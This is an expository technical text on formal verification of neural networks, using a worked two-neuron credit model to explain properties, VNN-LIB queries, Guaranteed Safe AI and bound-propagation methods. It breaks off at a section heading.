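# Verifying learned components: formal proof, checkable explanation, and explicit rules as an alternative

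## What it means to verify a trained component

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers developed it for circuits and for programs that people write line by line. Many systems now also contain a learned component, such as a neural network that scores loan applicants, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from a programmer's instructions. A bank that uses such a network may want to know that no applicant, including applicants it has never seen, will get a decision the bank has ruled out. To find out, someone has to write the property down, prove or refute it, and check the proof. For very large models, they may have to settle for a weaker guarantee. The bank could instead write the decision as explicit rules or as an ontology (a set of logical statements about a domain), which a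 program can check by logic. People often assume that rules and ontologies are easier to check than a network, but that assumption needs testing.

### Proof and testing

A test runs the system on one input and compares the output with the right answer, so it shows only whether the system is correct on that input. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gives the example of a car whose network reads camera images of 1000 by 600 pixels. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible images, a number with over four million digits, so any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. The usual evidence for a learned component is its score on a test set, which estimates how often the component errs on inputs like those in the set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that verification determines whether any input in a declared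 set can change the component's output and provides a certificate for the answer.

The best-known success with ordinary software is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, specified how the kernel should behave in every situation and proved that its 8,700 lines of C always follow that specification. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked each step of the proof. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the cache management and the hardware were correct. Later proofs covered the binary code in some configurations, which removed the need to assume the compiler was correct.

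According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, such as the boot code. The project still runs hundreds of tests on every code change. Some test the proof's assumptions, and others check that the specification describes what the developers wanted.

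Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. They separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"), and a proof can answer only the first question.

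For decades proofs like these took years of expert work, but in 2026 they became much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In November Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, reported that AI agents had written about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof for the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. That proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026),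 in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling. This is a problem for learned components, because they tend to lack specifications.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix A, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function f. The result, f(Ax + b), is the input to the next layer (notation from Bollig's 2026 lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks*). Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron. In a ReLU network, f is max(0, z), applied to each entry separately, though the last layer often has no activation function. A ReLU neuron passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off.

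The running example here is a credit model with two such neurons. It takes an applicant's income x1 and debt x2, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes the score

s = max(0, x1 − x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

The bank approves the applicant when s is at least 0.1. The weights are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple; real training would produce long decimals. For an applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2, the first neuron gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second gives max(0, 0) = 0. The score s is 0.6, so the bank approves.

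All possible applicants can be plotted in a square, with income running from left to right and debt from bottom to top. The first neuron is on below the diagonal where income equals debt. The second is on above the other diagonal, where income and debt add up to 1. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, one for each combination of on and off (an activation pattern), and inside each triangle the score is a linear function of income and debt.

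| Triangle | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left: low income, debt at least as high as income | off | off | 0 | decline |
| Bottom: low debt, income above debt | on | off | x1 − x2 | approve if income exceeds debt by at least 0.1 |
| Top: high debt, debt at least as high as income | off | on | 1 − x1 − x2 | decline |
| Right: high income, income above debt | on | on | 1 − 2·x2 | approve if debt is at most 0.45 |

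The applicant at (0.8, 0.2) is on the line between the bottom and right triangles. Both formulas give 0.6 there, as they must, since the score has no jumps.

### The verifier's question

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model has a property or to find an input for which the property fails. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P, the question is whether P holds of f(x) for every x in X.

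Suppose the bank wants the network to approve every applicant with income of at least 0.6 and debt of at most 0.3. There are infinitely many such applicants, so the network can't be run on each of them. Verifiers instead try to determine whether X contains a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. The property is true exactly when X contains no counterexample. The annual competition for these tools uses a file format in which each specification describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means "proved" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

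In the credit model, a counterexample would be an input in X with a score below 0.1. Income exceeds debt by at least 0.3 everywhere in X, so the first neuron is always on. If the second neuron is off, the score is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.3. If it is on, the score is 1 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. This proves that no counterexample exists.

Another property sounds just as reasonable but fails: the bank approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 0.1. An applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.6 scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the bank declines them. A tester who drew only from the bottom triangle would never see a failure, because every applicant there passes. Random testing across the whole square would find one quickly, since the failing applicants fill about a tenth of it. With thousands of inputs and a much thinner region of failure, it might not.

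A verifier returns one of three verdicts: verified, violated or unknown. Anyone can check a verdict of "violated" by running the network once on the counterexample. So when tools in the competition disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. A verdict of "verified" cannot be checked this quickly, and it can be trusted only if the verifier is sound.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standard terms. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if it reports every true property as true (given enough time, in practice). Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but verifies nothing. A program that guesses at counterexamples and answers "verified" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples,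 but it can also answer "verified" for a false property.

Many useful tools are sound and incomplete, as the credit model shows. Suppose a verifier checks the first property by bounding each neuron separately. Over the stated set, the first neuron's output is at least 0.3 and the second's is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. This bound is correct but too weak to establish 0.1, so if the verifier stopped here, it would return "unknown", although the lowest score in the set is 0.3. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's minimum with the second's maximum, which occur for different applicants. *FAME* (2026), a work on explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. A verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

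The competition scores a correct verdict at 10 points, an unknown at 0, and an incorrect result at −150, because a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

### Why trained components resist proof

The seL4 team had a specification to use in its proofs, whereas a lender that trains a network has a table of past loans and their outcomes. Seshia and colleagues observe that in machine learning, such labelled data is often the only specification. Bollig notes that it is extremely hard to state mathematically when an image shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. People can still write down partial requirements, for example that a small change to the input should not change the decision.

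A network's weights don't show what it was meant to compute. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it is much less clear what it computes. For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it gives 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so it seems to approximate the same function. But for the input (−5, −3), where the larger value is −3, all three of its neurons are off and it gives 0.07. We can't tell from the weights whether this is a fault or whether the network was never meant to handle negative inputs.

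The number of cases also makes verification difficult. Two neurons made four activation patterns, and n neurons make up to 2^n. A network of 300 neurons, tiny by current standards, can have about 10^90. Bollig proves that the question is decidable for ReLU networks, so some procedure always ends with the right answer. It may take far too long, since the exact problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out most cases without checking them one by one.

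A finished proof may not apply to the deployed program. Verifiers analyze a function on real numbers, while the program adds rounded numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the function but unsound for the program, a discrepancy known as the implementation gap.

Finally, a proof holds for one set of weights, and retraining changes them. Suppose the bank refits the credit model and the second neuron now counts two and a half times as much, so that s = max(0, x1 − x2) − 2.5·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). The applicant at (0.8, 0.2) still scores 0.6, so a spot check on that case would not reveal the change. But an applicant with the highest possible income, 1, and debt of 0.3 now scores 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05. The bank declines this applicant, even though the earlier proof, which is still correct for the old weights, guaranteed an approval.

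Changes to ordinary software can also invalidate its proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed the functional-correctness proof for a heavily changed configuration of the kernel in June 2026 and described the milestone as years in the making. Network verification is easier to repeat because its tools run automatically, so losing the proof for a small model just means running the verifier again. The loss is more serious when the first run took hours, or when the verifier passed the old model but returns "unknown" for the new one. For a component that keeps learning while in use, Seshia and colleagues say that either the original proof must allow for future changes in behaviour, or verification must continue alongside the learning.

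### The five challenges of 2016

Seshia and colleagues published the first version of their paper in July 2016 and revised it until 2020. It is an early attempt to set out the whole problem. They start from the usual picture of formal verification, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and answers yes or no. They then describe what becomes difficult when the system contains a learned component, using a car with automatic emergency braking as their example.

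1. *Modelling the environment.* A designer may not be able to list everything in city traffic that affects the car, let alone predict how people will drive. A model that allows for any behaviour at all keeps the proof sound, but it produces so many spurious failures that the results are useless. A model learned from data is only an estimate, and the proof has to carry that uncertainty along.

2. *Formal specification.* Besides the difficulty of defining a pedestrian, there is a mismatch of kind. Formal methods work with properties that are true or false, and machine learning works with costs and rewards that trade off against each other.

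3. *Modelling systems that learn.* The networks in the authors' own experiments had up to 60 million parameters. Learned components may also change in use, and some have requirements that make sense only in the context of the system around them.

4. *Efficient and scalable engines.* Verification of hardware and software took off because general-purpose solvers got better, and learned systems need comparable advances, including for questions about probabilities. Large systems also call for proofs put together from proofs about their parts. That is hard to arrange when one part is a perception network that nobody can specify.

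5. *Correctness by construction.* Ideally the design process would produce a component that satisfies its specification from the start. The authors doubt that this would ever cover everything, and they want safeguards at run time for situations without a guarantee.

A credit model avoids some of these difficulties because its formal environment is two numbers between 0 and 1, which is far simpler than traffic. Still, no proof about the network can establish that the stated income is true. None of the five challenges deals with rounding in the deployed program, a problem that later work emphasized.

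The fourth challenge has probably seen the most visible progress. The verification competition has run every year since 2020, and in 2026 its new specification format could express properties involving more than one network. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

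## Writing down what the component must do

Before a verifier can check the credit model, someone at the bank has to write a requirement as a formula. This is easy for "more income should never hurt an applicant", but some requirements have no known formula, and people then have to settle for proving something related.

### Four kinds of property

In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's score for an applicant x, and d(x) is the decision that follows from it.

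An output-range property sets limits on the output over a set of inputs X:

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in X.

The bank's earlier rule, that everyone with income of at least 0.6 and debt of at most 0.3 gets approval, has this form, with l = 0.1 and no upper limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from aviation. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and required the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in given ranges.

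Local robustness concerns one chosen applicant a and a distance ε:

d(x) = d(a) for every x with |x1 − a1| ≤ ε and |x2 − a2| ≤ ε.

The applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2 scores 0.6. If both numbers can change by up to ε, the score can fall to 0.6 − 2ε, so the approval is safe up to ε = 0.25. An applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.39 scores only 0.11, and a change of just over 0.005 in both numbers can turn the approval into a refusal. Better training can't remove such cases, because any model that approves some applicants and declines others has a boundary between them, and applicants close to it will fail the test. The bank therefore has to choose the applicants for whom it wants robustness, just as image benchmarks use particular test images. One benchmark in the 2025 competition allows each colour value of a chosen image to change by 1/255, a single step of brightness.

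Monotonicity in income compares two applicants with the same debt:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x1 ≤ x1′ and x2 = x2′.

Individual fairness, in its simplest form, also compares two applicants:

d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in a protected attribute.

The credit model satisfies this automatically, because income and debt are its only inputs. Suppose the bank adds an input g, which is 0 for men and 1 for women, and training changes the first neuron to max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.05·g). A man with income 0.5 and debt 0.38 then scores 0.12 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same figures scores 0.07 and doesn't. A verifier could find this pair. But the property is rather weak, because a model that uses an applicant's postcode and never receives their ethnicity will pass, however closely the two are linked.

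### Two copies of one network

The verifier's question set out earlier concerns a single input x. Local robustness fits that form because applicant a is fixed and the bank already knows the decision for a. In monotonicity and individual fairness, both applicants can vary, so the question has to be set up differently.

The usual solution is to run two copies of the network side by side. The pair (x, x′) becomes one input made of four numbers, and the two scores become one output made of two numbers. A counterexample to monotonicity in income is then a single input to the doubled network for which

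x1 ≤ x1′, x2 = x2′ and f(x) > f(x′).

The credit model has one. Suppose two applicants both have debt 0.9, but one has income 0.4 and the other 0.6. Debt exceeds income for both, so the first neuron is off. The second neuron gives 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3 for the poorer applicant and 0.5 for the richer one, so the extra income lowers the score from −0.3 to −0.5. Higher income lowers the score throughout the top triangle of the square, where the score is 1 − x1 − x2.

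The decision, unlike the score, is monotone in income. A counterexample would need f(x) ≥ 0.1 and f(x′) < 0.1, with the same conditions on income and debt as before. Across the four triangles, the bank approves an applicant exactly when debt is at most 0.45 and income exceeds debt by at least 0.1. Raising income can't make either condition false, so no counterexample exists.

The difference is harmless as long as the bank uses the score only to approve or decline at 0.1, because it declines everyone in the top triangle. Among approved applicants, the score never falls as income rises. But suppose the bank offers people below the cut-off a more expensive loan, at a yearly interest rate of 10 − 5s percent. At debt 0.9, the applicant with income 0.4 would pay 11.5% and the one with income 0.6 would pay 12.5%. If the bank instead lowered the cut-off to −0.4, it would approve the poorer applicant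 and decline the richer one, and every cut-off above −1 and up to 0 has the same flaw. A proof that the score is monotone would have covered the interest rate and every cut-off, while a proof about the decision covers only one cut-off.

Doubling the network makes the verifier's work harder because it squares the maximum number of activation patterns. The credit model's 4 patterns become up to 16 combinations. (A later section explains how verifiers avoid checking them all.) Checking a weaker requirement reduces the work. Collins Aerospace, for example, checks monotonicity only around particular test points, for shifts of between 5% and 20%. Other networks in the competition must be monotonic because of the job they do, such as those that predict how many rows a database query will return.

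### VNN-LIB 2.0

Verification tools read properties from a file in a common language, VNN-LIB, and the network from a separate file, usually in the ONNX format. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no way to write the two-copy query directly, because it assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this among four faults that the new version is meant to fix.

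People worked around the limit by merging networks into one file before verification. As Roy and colleagues point out, nobody deploys the merged file. The tool also can't detect that two parts of the merged network are identical, so it can't reuse results from one copy for the other. Even some properties of a single network required changes to the network. One competition benchmark requires the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of its input. The format couldn't express a condition on both input and output, so the benchmark's network has added connections that carry the input through to the output.

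The other three faults concern ambiguity. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and developers of different tools implemented incompatible variants of it. It had no types, so the author of a query couldn't specify whether a proof should hold for exact real numbers or for the rounded numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics, which would have defined exactly one mathematical problem for each file. Two tools could return different verdicts on the same file without either having a bug, because they were solving different problems.

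In version 2.0, the monotonicity query for the credit model looks like this (leaving out the line with the version number):

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input B real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= B[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
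(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (> S[0] T[0]))
```

A[0] and A[1] are the first applicant's income and debt, and B[0] and B[1] are the second applicant's. The "equal-to" line means that both declarations refer to the same network file. As before, the file describes a counterexample, so the tool should report "satisfiable" and might return the pair with incomes 0.4 and 0.6.

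Replacing "equal-to" with "isomorphic-to" declares two networks with the same structure and different weights, which is useful after retraining. The bank could ask a verifier for an applicant whom the old credit model approves and the retrained one declines. The verifier would find people like the earlier applicant with income 1 and debt 0.3.

Writing the type "real" in a query makes the implementation gap explicit but does not close it. The tool may then treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the query's author accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the program that runs. An author who wants a proof about rounded arithmetic writes a type such as "float32" instead, and the tool must then reason about that arithmetic.

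The meaning of a query also depends on the meaning of the network file, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues worked around the missing semantics by listing what any network format must provide, such as its number types and the function that each network computes. They defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list and checked the definitions for consistency in the proof assistant Agda. VNN-LIB is now precise, but a query about an ONNX network will not have a complete formal meaning until someone specifies ONNX.

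### Properties without a formula

For some requirements, such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody can write a formula over pixels, so a better file format doesn't help. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, notes that formal verification often can't deal with semantic properties (those that depend on what an input means) because they typically have no analytical form.

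Local robustness partly avoids this problem. A person labels one image as a pedestrian, and the property requires the same label for every image close to it. The formula therefore has to define "close" but not "pedestrian". But closeness in pixel values poorly captures the changes that matter on a road. The workshop report criticizes research on attacks against vision systems for often considering only small changes in pixel values, while real disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene.

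A second network can also define the set of inputs. In one competition benchmark, a generative network takes an image of a handwritten digit and produces slanted versions of it, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier gets all of them right. Slanting is closer to a change that might really happen, but the generative network is now part of the specification. If it slants digits unrealistically, the proof covers the wrong images.

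Language is harder still, since "close" has no obvious meaning for sentences. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. To deal with this, the safeNLP benchmark, which Marco Casadio and three colleagues proposed for the competition, uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each sentence into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A small network then sorts the embeddings into two classes.

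There are two such networks. One is for questions about whether a chatbot is human, which recent EU legislation requires chatbots to answer truthfully, and the other is for medical queries. Each takes 30 numbers, passes them through 128 ReLU neurons and gives two outputs, which makes about 4,200 weights and biases. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, Casadio's group built each property in four steps:

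1. They took a sentence from the positive class.
2. They produced variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. They computed the embedding of every variant.
4. They drew the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains all these embeddings.

The property is that the network classifies every point in the box as positive. The benchmark has 1,080 of these queries, each with a 20-second time limit. Modern verifiers can handle networks of this size.

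If the bank used a filter like this on its own chatbot, it would learn nothing new from such a proof about the variants used to build the box, since running the network on each of them gives the same answer. The proof is valuable only if the box also contains other rewordings that nobody generated.

A rough calculation suggests that many won't. Suppose the box comes from m variants, and someone writes one more of the same kind. In any single dimension, the new variant is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 values. It falls outside the box if it has the highest or the lowest value, which happens with probability 2/(m + 1). It has to avoid this in all 30 dimensions. If the dimensions were independent, the chance of landing in the box would be

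((m − 1)/(m + 1))^30.

With 10 variants this is about 0.2%, and with 100 it is about 55%. Real embeddings have correlated dimensions, so the true figures will differ, but a box drawn tightly around a sample tends to miss new cases when there are this many dimensions.

The box also contains many points that aren't rewordings. It has 2^30 corners, about a billion, and nearly all of them are far from any sentence used to build it. A counterexample at such a point may not correspond to any sentence, and then the verdict of "violated" is a false alarm. Worse, the box may contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, and then a verdict of "verified" proves that the network gets that sentence wrong.

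Finally, the proof covers the small network but not Sentence-BERT, the far larger model that maps each sentence to a point in the small network's input space. "Verified" here means only that the classifier treats a region of that space consistently. This is useful to know, but it falls well short of proving that the filter recognises every way of asking whether a chatbot is human.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

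All the properties so far relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Often people care about what happens afterwards. A bank would like to know that the people it approves can afford their loans, and a carmaker that its cars don't hit anyone. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving properties of this kind, for AI systems up to and including very capable ones. Their proposal has three parts:

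- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Describing outcomes can make a specification easier to write. For example, "the car never touches a pedestrian" is simple to state in a world model that has positions for cars and people, but the world model must then relate those positions to camera images.

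Some outcomes remain hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and their circumstances, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A measurable stand-in may track harm well under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for the stand-in.

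The credit model shows how the three parts fit together. Suppose the bank wants never to approve anyone whose true income is below their debt. The network receives only stated income, so the bank needs a world model, which here is an assumption about how stated income relates to true income, for example that nobody overstates their income by more than 0.1. Given this assumption, the bank can prove that everyone the network approves has a true income at least as high as their debt, because the network approves people only when their stated income exceeds their debt by at least 0.1. Now an applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.4 claims an income of 0.5. The score is exactly 0.1, so the bank approves the loan. The proof is valid, but its assumption was false because this applicant overstated their income by 0.2.

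The central objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the match between the symbols and the world is itself unproved. Dickson's main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites one analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80% in place.

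Dickson adds that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state. A customer with a proof about a machine would also need to know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

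*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the proponents' reply. They agree that the guarantees are about a model, but argue that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the world can actually do. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. For the virus, they suggest checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell and rejecting it if so, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup when they diverge. The proponents also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least puts them in writing.

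Much of this holds up, but Dickson describes the proponents as mostly wanting proofs of zero failures, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept bounds on probability. They give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, the guarantee is only about 37% with an error rate of one in a thousand per step, and 99.9% with one in a million, so the model has to be very accurate. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, since no proof can supply it.

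A model cautious enough to be sound may be too cautious to be useful. If the bank assumed that applicants might overstate their income by any amount, its model would be sound, but the bank could never use it to prove an approval safe. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the idea that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible", and adds that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. The remark about monitors seems unfair, because a guarantee with a stated assumption gives engineers something definite to monitor. But another commenter there asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which is difficult to answer. The proponents don't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because language is too open a domain. They recommend it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical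 grids and supply chains.

Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, gave a different answer in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*: engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. This works well for a program's own behavior. A commenter replied that it doesn't extend to harm the program causes in other systems, because to prove that a program will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, one would first have to describe every such bug.

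Events since 2024 have supported part of Dickson's case. Dickson expected AI to help with proving theorems and much less with modelling and specification, which fits the bottleneck that Tolmach and Klaus describe for software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas. In November 2025, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research and widened its work on tools for mathematical assurance beyond its earlier focus on controlling physical systems. Dalrymple explained that frontier models were likely to acquire the needed abilities anyway, and that results come faster in information technology. The leading candidate for a first demonstration is now a formally verified firewall. A specification can describe the data packets that a firewall handles down to the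 last bit, so much less depends on the world model than it would for a car or a virus.

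## Bounding what a network can output

For any set of applicants, a verifier can compute limits that the score never crosses. If the lower limit is 0.1 or more, the credit model approves every applicant in the set. These methods are fast but incomplete. They are sound apart from rounding error, which a later section covers.

Suppose the bank wants the credit model to approve every applicant with income between 0.6 and 1 and debt between 0 and 0.4. This property is local robustness with ε = 0.2 for the applicant with income 0.8 and debt 0.2. That applicant's approval is safe up to ε = 0.25, so the property is true (the lowest score in the set is 0.2). The verifier has to determine this from the weights.

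### Interval propagation

Interval propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, starting from the inputs. To get the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit. For the upper limit it does the reverse. If W⁺ holds the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ the negative ones, inputs between l and u give outputs between

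l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases, so the method simply applies it to both limits. For the credit model this gives:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input of first neuron, x1 − x2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Output of first neuron | 0.2 | 1 |
| Input of second neuron, x1 + x2 − 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output of second neuron | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score | −0.2 | 1 |

The lower limit of −0.2 is below 0.1, so the verdict is "unknown". As in the earlier example of a loose bound, the two extremes come from different applicants, here one with income 0.6 and one with income 1.

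Intervals can be too wide even without a ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each result is between −2 and 2. The sum of the two results is twice the first input, so it is also between −2 and 2, but adding their intervals gives −4 to 4. The excess can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

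### Linear bounds

A better method describes each neuron's limits as linear formulas, so that terms can cancel. Stable neurons need no approximation, because their output is either equal to their input or zero. For an unstable neuron, whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper limit is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

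The lower limit is a line through the origin,

max(0, z) ≥ αz,

and it holds for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, the first neuron is always on and equals x1 − x2. The second is unstable, with l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, so its output is at most 0.5z + 0.2. Since the score subtracts this output, the upper line gives a lower limit on the score:

s ≥ (x1 − x2) − 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.2 = 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.3.

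This formula is lowest at income 0.6 and debt 0.4, where it equals 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.0. That is higher than −0.2 because half of the income term has cancelled, but it is still below 0.1, so the verdict is again "unknown". At that point the second neuron's input and output are both exactly 0, while the upper line allows an output of 0.2.

Deeper networks need backward substitution, the method behind the tools DeepPoly and CROWN. To find a lower limit, the verifier:

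1. writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer;
2. replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line;
3. collects terms, which leaves a linear formula in the neurons of the layer before;
4. repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, and then sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula smallest.

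The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound the input of every neuron in the earlier layers, usually by the same procedure. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a practical network can have millions of neurons, and therefore millions of these bounds to compute.

The slope α made no difference above, because the lower limit on the score used only the second neuron's upper line. It matters when the bank asks for an upper limit, for instance to show that the model declines everyone with debt of at least 0.8, whatever their income. Now both neurons are unstable. The first neuron's input ranges from −1 to 0.2, so its output is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/6. The second neuron's output is at least α(x1 + x2 − 1). Together they give

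s ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/6 − α(x1 + x2 − 1).

The right-hand side is highest at debt 0.8, with income at either 0 or 1, so the limit is the larger of 0.033 + 0.2α and 0.2 − 0.8α, where α is the slope. A slope of 0 gives 0.2 and a slope of 1 gives 0.233, both too high to prove a refusal. A slope of 1/6 gives 0.067, which is low enough to prove it.

DeepPoly sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule and would miss this proof. α-CROWN improves the slopes of all unstable neurons by gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so if the search stops early, the limit is still sound but may be less precise. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition from 2021 to 2024.

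### Abstract interpretation

Intervals and linear bounds are cases of abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. The analyst picks a family of shapes that are easy to compute with and, for each operation in the program, defines a rule that turns a shape containing all possible inputs into a shape containing all possible outputs. If every rule is sound, so is the whole analysis. In 2018 Timon Gehr and colleagues applied the technique to neural networks in a tool called AI2.

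Interval propagation uses boxes as its shapes. AI2 could also use zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched, slanted or flattened. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, income is 0.8 + 0.2·e1 and debt is 0.2 + 0.2·e2. The first neuron's output is then 0.6 + 0.2·e1 − 0.2·e2. The second neuron's input is 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2, and its output lies in a band between two parallel lines of slope 0.5. A new unknown, e3, covers the width of the band, so the output is 0.1 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2 + 0.1·e3. Subtracting gives

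s = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 − 0.3·e2 − 0.1·e3,

and the lowest possible value is again 0.0. Because both neurons use the same e1 and e2, the method keeps track of the fact that they belong to one applicant.

A zonotope's two lines must be parallel, so the lower line must have the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly can choose the lower slope, which Salman and colleagues say explains their advantage over earlier tools. For the applicants with debt of at least 0.8, the parallel lower line has slope 5/6 and gives a limit of 0.2, so a zonotope would fail to find that proof too.

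### The limits of relaxing one neuron at a time

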